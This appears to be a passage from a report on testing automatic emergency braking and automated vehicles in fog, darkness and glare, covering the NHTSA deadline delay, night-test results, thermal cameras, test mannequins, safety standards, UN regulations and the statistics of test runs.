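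Fog is hard to include in braking tests. Testers cannot schedule natural fog of a given density, and indoor fog covers too little road. A car could not reach 60 km/h, approach a mannequin and stop inside Cerema's 30 m hall. But regulators could test detection indoors by moving a mannequin through fog of measured density in front of a stationary car and recording the distance at which the system detects it.

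### Two more years

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving its automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The reason, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is that preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison added that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The announcement gives no pass rates, so it does not show how many cars failed, or whether darkness or speed caused more of the failures.

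In 2024 NHTSA had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. One car it tested had met all the requirements and many others had improved quickly, so it told carmakers that compliance by 2029 was practicable. It also said the law lets it set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology. By that reasoning, failures among 2025 models don't justify a delay on their own, because carmakers still had four years to fix them. They would justify one if cars had hardly improved since 2023, or if cars could pass only by braking for things that are not there. In its announcement, NHTSA claims that progress has been slow without showing it, and asks the public for data on needless braking.

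Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It notes that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the launch of driverless cars, which also brake automatically. The National Consumers League (2026) objected the same day.

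The five-year argument is stronger than the 90% figure. Much of that equipment comes from a voluntary pledge that 20 carmakers made in 2016, which covers low-speed braking for vehicles ahead and does not require cars to detect pedestrians at night. The carmakers have now met the pledge for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. NHTSA argued in 2024 that most deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h, which is faster than the speeds the pledge covers.

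NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year, counting both pedestrians and people in vehicles. At that rate, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths if no carmaker met the standard early. Many carmakers will improve their systems anyway, so the true number should be lower.

The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days after its formal publication, so the 2029 deadline stands for now. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. Carmakers asked for such a procedure in 2024, but NHTSA refused. The procedure could improve detection of degradation if the checks include gradual loss of vision as well as blocked sensors.

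A court could still change the rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' trade association, challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since that February at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

### Ratings for car buyers

Rating programmes can move faster than regulation because they only publish scores and count on buyers to prefer better cars. In December 2024, NHTSA added pedestrian AEB to its New Car Assessment Program, starting with 2026 models, but later delayed the start by a year (NHTSA, 2025). In September 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reported that 102 models from ten carmakers met new criteria for pedestrian protection. These criteria appear to cover how badly the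 front of a car would injure someone it hits, which the agency tests separately from braking.

Ratings have limited influence on carmakers. Only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view cameras while NHTSA recommended them but did not require them. Pedestrian braking may spread even more slowly because it protects people other than the buyer.

Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018. Its night-time crossing tests have used street lamps and low beams, while its tests with a pedestrian walking along the road ahead have used high beams and no street lamps. The crossing tests cover the lit streets that FMVSS 127 skips, but they are easier for a visible camera than a crossing on an unlit road. For 2026, Euro NCAP widened the range of variations on its standard scenarios so that a system tuned to one exact set of conditions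 should score lower.

IIHS runs its night test on an unlit track, testing low beams and high beams separately. The car drives at 20 and 40 km/h toward an adult mannequin crossing its path, and at 40 and 60 km/h toward one standing near the edge of the lane. In the first results, from 2022, only four of 23 cars earned the top rating, and 12 earned the lowest rating or no credit at all. Most of the same cars had done well by day. In 2019, the motoring club AAA had found that the pedestrian systems on all four cars it tested were ineffective at night, so the best systems had improved a good deal in three years.

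The top-rated cars in 2022 had no thermal camera, so a visible camera with suitable headlamps and software can handle an unlit track at up to 60 km/h. The poor results of other models therefore do not show that visible cameras are inadequate in the dark at these speeds.

### Why reflective strips can hide a pedestrian

Clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see can make them harder for some cars to detect. In a study IIHS published in January 2025, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models, approached a crossing mannequin at 40 km/h in the dark. IIHS varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black or in clothing with reflective material, including strips like those road workers wear. The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it only once. The Honda and the Mazda did worse when the mannequin wore reflective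 strips than plain black.

Reflective strips send more light back to the car than any cloth, so lack of light cannot explain this. The likely cause is the trained detector, which has learned what people look like mostly from pictures of ordinary clothes. At night it may receive a few bright bars with nothing recognisable between them. The camera may also shorten its exposure because of the strips, which would make the rest of the person darker. Training the detector on more images of people in reflective clothing would address the first cause, and better exposure control would address the second.

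Three models are too few to show how common the fault is, though the Subaru shows that it is avoidable. The fault matters because road workers and emergency crews wear these strips for standing in traffic at night. A thermal camera should be much less affected because it detects the warmth of the whole body, but IIHS did not test one.

### Does pedestrian braking prevent crashes in the dark?

Track tests cannot show whether these systems prevent crashes on real roads, where people appear at all distances and drivers also brake. The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 IIHS study that NHTSA cites for a 25 to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. It compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without pedestrian AEB, mostly from the 2017 to 2020 model years. Cars with the system hit pedestrians about a third less often in daylight and under street lighting, but just as often on unlit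 roads at night. The study also found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning.

Traffic is often fast on unlit roads, so the effects of darkness and speed are hard to separate. Car buyers who choose the system might also drive more carefully, but that would exaggerate its benefit in every condition, so it cannot explain why the benefit vanished only in some. The result fits the track tests of the time, in which most cars did poorly without street lamps.

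The average doesn't show how much this matters for deaths. Suppose pedestrian AEB prevents 30% of pedestrian deaths where it works, and half of the 77% that happen in the dark are on unlit roads. If the system does nothing there, it prevents about 18% of all pedestrian deaths instead of 30%.

A larger study, published in early 2025 by a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, found that pedestrian AEB had a smaller effect, reducing crashes in which the front of a single car struck someone outside a vehicle by 9%. The study covered more carmakers than the IIHS study and also counted cyclists, whom early systems were not always designed to detect. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, but the lower figure is a reason not to treat 25 to 27% as settled.

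Neither study covers the newest cars. The best 2026 models may do better on unlit roads than the 2017 to 2020 models did, but good results on a track at up to 60 km/h are not enough to show that they do. Only crash records from unlit roads can settle the question, and those take several years to accumulate.

### A thermal prototype against production cars

The main trial of a thermal-equipped car in the American tests comes from Teledyne FLIR, which sells thermal cameras. Its *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes tests by the engineering firm VSI Labs "in collaboration with" Teledyne FLIR. The tests compared a prototype that combined a thermal camera with other sensors against several 2024 production cars. Every car passed every test by day, but only the prototype passed them all at night.

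The summary does not say who funded the trial. Since Teledyne FLIR took part in the trial, published it and sells the product that won, the result should be treated as the manufacturer's own evidence. The summary also gives no results for each car, so a production car that failed one night run counts the same as one that failed them all. The prototype's engineers and the production cars' makers all knew the scenarios in advance, but the prototype did not have to satisfy customers who object to needless braking. Without a count of false alarms, readers cannot tell how much of the prototype's success came from better vision and how much from braking more readily.

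Teledyne FLIR reports that in NHTSA's 2023 tests, the smallest and lightest of five cars passed every FMVSS 127 test, although no production car of that size had a thermal camera. The other four failed at least two scenarios each. The smallest car's result contradicts the company's conclusion that thermal cameras are essential for detecting pedestrians effectively at night. The more defensible conclusion is that a thermal camera makes the night tests easier to pass, especially for heavy vehicles that need more room to stop.

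That conclusion is plausible, because a thermal camera can detect pedestrians well beyond the reach of low beams, as Jobert and colleagues' range trials showed. An independent trial with the same mannequin, matched headlamps and a count of false alarms could show how much that extra distance helps in a production car.

### What the mannequin leaves out

The official mannequin imitates how a person appears to visible cameras and radar. NHTSA's 2024 rule specifies its size, posture, visual appearance, radar reflection and limb movement, but does not require it to be warm. It wears a black shirt and blue trousers.

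An unheated mannequin is therefore at about air temperature. On a mild night, a thermal camera may show it as a faint figure, darker than the road, unlike most of the people in a detector's training data. A system that fuses several sensors could even perform worse with a thermal camera than without one, if its network has learned to rely on heat. The rule does not require a particular type of sensor, but testing with an unheated mannequin gives visible cameras and radar an advantage.

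Teledyne FLIR recommends heated mannequins, which are already on sale. They would make the tests fairer only if their heat were realistic. On a freezing night, a mannequin heated evenly to skin temperature would stand out about four times as strongly as a good winter coat does, so the test would overstate the thermal camera's performance. A realistic mannequin would need a warm face and hands, cooler clothes, and temperatures that change with the weather. FMVSS 127 allows testing at up to 40°C, so testers could also choose a warm night close to thermal crossover, when a pedestrian and the background look equally warm to the camera. A car that relied only on its thermal camera might fail that test, as it might on a real street in the same conditions.

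The mannequin's black shirt is fairly hard for a visible camera to detect, so the test is not lenient in this respect. But one outfit cannot represent the range of real clothes, as the reflective strips showed, and a carmaker can train its detector on the exact mannequin used in the test. The Michigan study found that a garment's visible colour is a poor guide to how it looks to a near-infrared camera, so a test for those cameras would have to specify how the cloth reflects near-infrared light. An event camera would have most trouble with the standing mannequin, because its legs do not move.

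The braking tests include no glare. The tester may not drive towards a sun that is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's heading, and other vehicles must stay at least 7.4 m from the path on each side unless a scenario calls for them. No oncoming car shines its headlamps at the camera, though this happens often on real two-lane roads. The gated-camera tests in the Cerema hall showed that such glare is one of the conditions in which visible cameras do worst, so leaving it out makes the braking tests easier for them. A simple way to include it would be to park a car in the next lane, facing the test car with its low beams on.

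## How can a maker show that an automated vehicle is safe in low visibility?

Official braking tests take place in clear air, so a maker has to show by other means that its car is safe in fog, smoke and glare. Checking that the sensors work is not enough. In dense fog, a visible camera still works as designed, sends every image to the computer and passes its self-test, but the car can hit a pedestrian hidden by the fog.

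ISO 26262, an international standard, covers faults such as a broken cable or a corrupted memory chip. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. The rating determines how reliable the electronics must be. For the most critical functions, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. If a car ran into dense fog once every 100 hours and its cameras failed each time, they would fail at a million times that rate.

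ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers the hazards that remain when nothing has broken. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies in the system's specification or performance. The specification is insufficient if it doesn't set how fast the car may drive when it can see only 25 m, for example, and the performance is insufficient if the detector misses a pedestrian whose outline the camera recorded. In *Navigating SOTIF (ISO 21448) and Ensuring Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Shinde, then a safety engineer at the robotaxi company Cruise, describes the standard's subject as external factors that act on an existing weakness in the function.

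According to ISO, ISO 21448 applies to emergency braking and to automation levels 1 to 5, but not to cyberattacks. It also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, so to follow it, the maker of a level 2 system has to allow for drivers who stop watching the road because the car has handled fog before. The standard is guidance and does not directly create legal duties. The identical British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), was under review in 2026.

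### One pedestrian in fog at night

For example, a driverless taxi might carry passengers at up to 50 km/h at night and detect pedestrians with visible cameras. At 50 km/h, it needs 21 m to stop on a dry road and 40 m on a slippery one, according to the stopping formula.

The maker's engineers start by looking for triggering conditions. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, defines these as the specific conditions in a scenario that set off a reaction which may lead to a hazardous event. A useful triggering condition would be more specific than "fog", such as fog with an MOR of 50 m, dipped headlamps, a pedestrian in a dark coat and a wet road. The fog and the coat shorten the distance at which the detector finds the pedestrian, and the wet road nearly doubles the distance the car needs to stop. Any one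 of these alone might be harmless, so engineers have to search for combinations.

The hazard is that the car brakes too late or not at all. If the detector first finds the pedestrian at 25 m on the slippery road, the car is still travelling at about 34 km/h when it reaches them. The analysis also has to cover unnecessary braking, since a car that brakes hard for a bright patch of fog may be hit from behind.

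Next the maker needs an acceptance criterion, a statement of how rare the collision must be. ISO 21448 mentions principles, such as doing no worse than comparable human-driven cars, but gives no number. As an invented example, suppose human drivers hit a pedestrian once in 10 million km of night fog, and a pedestrian steps into a car's path once every 10,000 km. Human drivers then fail in one encounter in 1,000, and the taxi must fail less often than that. Real figures are hard to find because crash records rarely include the distance people drove in fog.

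Engineers base the tests on the triggering conditions. BSI's example of the design work is an analysis of whether the sensors perform well enough in the environment where the car will drive. The engineers might have a pedestrian wear the dark coat in a fog chamber and record the distance at which the detector first finds them. If that is only 25 m, the maker can limit the taxi to 39 km/h in such fog, stop operating in it or add a thermal camera. The maker then has to test again, because each remedy brings its own triggering conditions. For a thermal camera, these include fog with large droplets and a wall as warm as the pedestrian.

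Part of the remaining risk comes from known scenarios in which the vehicle still sometimes fails, and the maker can estimate that part from its tests. The rest comes from scenarios nobody thought of. Testers can find these only by driving widely in real traffic, and the maker has to keep searching for them after the vehicles go into service.

### Writing fog into the operational design domain

In principle, the easiest way to deal with dense fog is to exclude it from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its automated system is designed to work. According to a guide from the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2022), the US transport department's 2016 definition of the ODD already included weather and whether it is day or night. The definition for the UN's automated lane-keeping rule adds traffic, infrastructure and other conditions.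 These definitions list kinds of conditions but set no limits, so a maker can decide what "light fog" means.

ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives makers a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain. It divides the domain into scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. Environmental conditions include weather, light, and airborne particles such as fog, dust and smoke. A maker can then set a value for each entry, such as an MOR of at least 100 m on unlit roads. BSI published a similar scheme, PAS 1883, in 2020, and ASAM's OpenODD format is meant to make such descriptions readable by software.

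A limit in metres of visibility describes only visible light, and Shields's measurements showed that it does not predict thermal range. A maker that relies on a thermal camera therefore also needs a limit based on thermal extinction, and a way to measure that extinction from the car.

### When fog thickens on the way

A rule against driving in dense fog makes a car safer only if the car can measure how dense the fog is. Suppose tests show that the detector finds pedestrians at 50 m when the MOR is 100 m, so the maker allows speeds up to 83 km/h on a dry road when the MOR is at least 100 m. The car is driving at 83 km/h, and its software estimates an MOR of 100 m when the true value is 50 m. If detection distance shrinks in proportion to visibility, the detector finds pedestrians at 25 m, and the car hits one at about 67 km/h. This happens even though the maker's limit was sensible and the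 software estimated that the car was within it.

Estimating fog from a moving car is hardest on empty, unlit roads, where the estimate matters most. Ding and colleagues' method, for example, compares objects at several distances, and would have few to compare on such a road.

An automated car also needs a safe way to stop or hand over control when it meets fog that its domain excludes. A level 3 car hands control back to the driver, and UN Regulation 157, the UN's rule for automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 m of fog in that time. A level 4 car has to reach a safe place by itself. If the nearest lay-by is 2 km away and the car can safely drive at only 39 km/h, it spends about three minutes outside its domain. Stopping in the lane is quicker but leaves the passengers in the path of drivers who can't see them. So a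 maker that excludes dense fog still has to show that the car can drive through it slowly to reach a safe place.

### What the standards and regulations require

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is safe, with evidence for each claim. For the taxi, the top claim might be that it stops for pedestrians in night fog. That claim depends on others: that the taxi recognises when visibility is below its limit, that it slows down enough, that its detector works at the remaining distance and that it can reach a stopping place. An assessor can then look for the weakest claim. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for any of them.

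ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, is relevant to the claim about the detector. It requires the maker to define what data the network should learn from, check the data for gaps and monitor the network in use. This process should reveal, for example, whether a training set has almost no pedestrians in night fog.

The regulations are binding where a country applies them. Regulation 157 requires a car that keeps its lane by itself at 60 km/h to detect what is at least 46 m ahead. That distance is enough to stop on a dry road but not on a slippery one, where the formula gives 56 m. The car must also detect conditions that shorten its range and respond, for example by slowing down, handing back control or not switching on. The maker describes these responses and the approval authority assesses them, but the regulation sets no fog density at which they must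 work. In 2022, Duthon and colleagues described the permitted use as slow motorway traffic in clear weather. The maximum speed has since risen to 130 km/h.

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require the system to detect when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for and to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The rules first covered vehicles built in small series.

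On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The two texts have the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise each other's approvals and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law, including countries where makers certify their own cars. New UN regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so Regulation 185 should take effect in early 2027.

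Both texts use a competent human driver as the benchmark. Within its domain, the system must be at least as safe as such a driver and must prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle-security company. If a person who should take over does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. The maker also needs a safety case, a company-wide safety management system and a way to monitor its vehicles after sale.

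This benchmark is useful in fog because a competent driver slows down, so a car that holds 80 km/h when it can see only 25 m plainly fails. But the texts don't give a speed for each level of visibility, and two assessors could disagree about a car doing 50 km/h. The UN's guidance document could reduce such disagreement. One draft section covers driving outside the operational design domain (ODD), and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that negotiators replaced the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" as part of a compromise. The change makes sense for fog, since a car caught in a sudden fog bank has broken no rule if it responds properly. The guidance document was due to go before the UN's working party in September 2026.

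The UN expects less of level 2 systems. Its regulation on driver-control assistance allows for a system that "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions", because the driver remains in control (UN text in the EU's Official Journal). This approach relies on the driver to guard against late warnings like those NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's system.

| Document | What it requires for low visibility | Status in early December 2026 |
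|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find triggering conditions, test them, judge the remaining risk | Voluntary, under review |
| ISO 34503 | A common way to describe fog, smoke and light in a domain | Voluntary, from 2023 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that covers leaving the domain | Voluntary, third edition from 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Training and test data that match the domain | Voluntary, from 2024 |
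| UN Regulation 157 | 46 m of range at 60 km/h, and a response when range shrinks | In force since 2021 |
| EU 2022/1426 | Recognise the edge of the domain and stop safely | In force since 2022 |
| UN Regulation 185 and global technical regulation | Match a competent driver within the domain, with a safe fallback | Adopted in June 2026 |
| China's GB 44721 | A safe stop if the person at level 3 does not take over | Applies to new models from July 2027 |

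The maker fills the gaps by choosing the fog density, the droplet size, the pedestrian's clothes, the acceptable failure rate and the sensors, and must defend these choices to an assessor. An assessor who knows little about fog may accept a chamber test with fine droplets as proof of safety in every kind of fog. Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix (2026), in *Type Approval for ADS*, see possible mismatches between regulations and propose using the operational design domain (ODD) to connect them. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

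### Wipers and headlamps without a driver

The United States has no comparable approval process. Makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. Its recent proposals for driverless cars mostly remove requirements written for cars with human drivers.

In March NHTSA (2026) proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from its standards for windscreen wipers, washers, defrosting and defogging, reasoning that these standards exist to give a driver a clear view. But a visible-light camera behind the windscreen relies on the same wipers. NHTSA addresses this in one passage, warning that failing to monitor the sensors or clear obstructions from them could be a safety defect. The warning makes the maker responsible but sets no test, so the agency may learn of a weak cleaning system only after crashes. Comments closed on 15 April.

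A second proposal, published on 26 October, would limit some requirements for controlling the headlamp beam to vehicles with manual controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). It would also allow optional cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself. Software in a driverless car has to choose between low and high beams. That choice affects how far a visible camera can see, so a maker should test it as part of the detection system. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the draft would also drop a fixed 12.8-volt test for some headlamps so that makers can certify LED systems at suitable voltages.

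Neither proposal measures how well a car drives in poor visibility. Under a separate item on its agenda, NHTSA would ask the public how to assess automated driving with objective, repeatable tests.

### What each kind of test can prove

In a fog chamber, engineers can set the fog's density and repeat it, which nobody can do outdoors. The chamber's main limit is its length. By day, engineers can use denser fog to simulate longer distances, because the contrast that remains depends only on the distance divided by the meteorological optical range (MOR). A pedestrian at 25 m in fog with an MOR of 25 m keeps 5% of their contrast, as does one at 69 m in fog with an MOR of 69 m. If the engineers also shrink the chamber image 2.8 times, the pedestrian at 25 m covers the same number of pixels as one at 69 m.

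Substituting a shorter chamber test for a road test fails at night. Most backscatter comes from the first few metres of fog, and that distance stays the same when the test is shortened. If the beam and the camera's view overlap from 5 m onwards, the chamber test has only about a ninth as much backscatter, relative to the light returning from the pedestrian, as the road test. A maker that used it would overestimate how well its visible camera performs. The fine droplets in the Cerema hall also make thermal cameras look better than they are, by day and at night.

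Simple mistakes can also spoil chamber tests. Duthon and colleagues used a wrong exposure setting for some of their rain measurements and noticed only after the cameras had left Cerema, when it was too late to repeat the measurements. They presented the trial as a method for characterising an ODD and planned track tests to complete it.

Simulation can vary the fog, the clothes and the pedestrian's path thousands of times at little cost, but its results depend on how accurately its equations model fog. Mohamed and Huang's detectors, trained on simulated fog, found very little in real fog. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the UN framework requires makers to use credible methods of simulation, track and road testing. Engineers can check a simulator's credibility by simulating runs they have already carried out in a chamber. If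 the simulated detector first finds the pedestrian at 22 m and the real one at 15 m, the simulated fog makes detection too easy. Good agreement would justify using the simulator for conditions between those the engineers measured, but hardly for denser fog or larger droplets.

Engineers can test new software by replaying recordings from real drives. The fog, noise and dirt are real, and the team can check every new version on the same recordings. But the recorded car does not brake when the new software would have braked, so replay tests detection better than driving. The results are also specific to the cameras that made the recordings, and they leave out fog that test drivers were unwilling to enter.

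Road driving is the most realistic test and the slowest. In the taxi example, a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 10,000 km of night fog, so collecting 3,000 such encounters would take 30 million km in night fog. If night fog made up 0.5% of all driving, the fleet would have to drive 6 billion km in total, which would take 10,000 cars about eight years at 200 km a day. Road driving is therefore better for finding scenarios nobody thought of than for measuring a failure rate.

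### How many runs are enough?

A car that passes five runs out of five may still be dangerous. If its true failure rate were 45%, it would pass all five with probability 0.55⁵, which is 5%. Five clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above 45% at 95% confidence, but nothing lower. For n runs without a failure, the upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
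|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the taxi fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, its maker needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the maker needs about 4,740 runs in total. If the engineers then change the software to fix that failure, the count should in principle start again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

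The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Thirty runs on one evening share the same fog, mannequin and camera settings, so they provide less evidence than one run on each of thirty evenings. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per session and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same session. With 100 sessions of 30 runs and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as about 440 independent runs, and the limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.7%.

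Testing varied conditions also requires more runs. If 3,000 runs are spread evenly over 300 combinations of fog density, droplet size, clothing and lighting, each combination gets ten. Ten runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 26% in that combination, and the car's weakness may appear in only one combination.

A maker can reduce the amount of testing needed by proving two safeguards separately. Suppose a collision happens only if the detector misses the pedestrian and the visibility monitor also fails to slow the car. If each fails less than once in 30 times, and the failures are independent, both fail together in fewer than one case in 900. About 90 test runs without a failure are enough for each safeguard. But the failures may not be independent, because fog can make both safeguards fail at once if they use the same camera images. Using a separate sensor would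 make independence easier to defend, but the maker would still have to test both safeguards together in the same fog.

### Should regulators require a particular sensor?

One argument for requiring specific equipment is that safety is hard to prove. An inspector can check for a thermal camera in minutes, but judging a safety case takes months and a great deal of expertise. Some sensors are also physically unable to do some tasks, and a second kind of sensor can reveal when the first is failing.

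An added sensor may contribute little to detection, and in some of the fusion tests an extra camera made it worse. A rule that required thermal cameras would help little in fog with large droplets, and it might discourage makers from developing something better. It would also raise the price of cars, which could delay the arrival of automatic pedestrian braking on cheaper models. The UN regulations and the American braking rule both leave the choice of sensor to the maker.

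The arguments against prescribing a sensor are stronger, but they don't justify leaving performance undefined. A regulator could require a car to detect a realistically warm mannequin at the stopping distance for its speed, in fog of a stated meteorological optical range (MOR), once with small droplets and once with large ones. It could also require the car to slow down by itself when the fog is denser than that. A maker could meet such a rule with sensors good enough for 80 km/h, or with visible cameras alone by limiting the car to 39 km/h in that fog.
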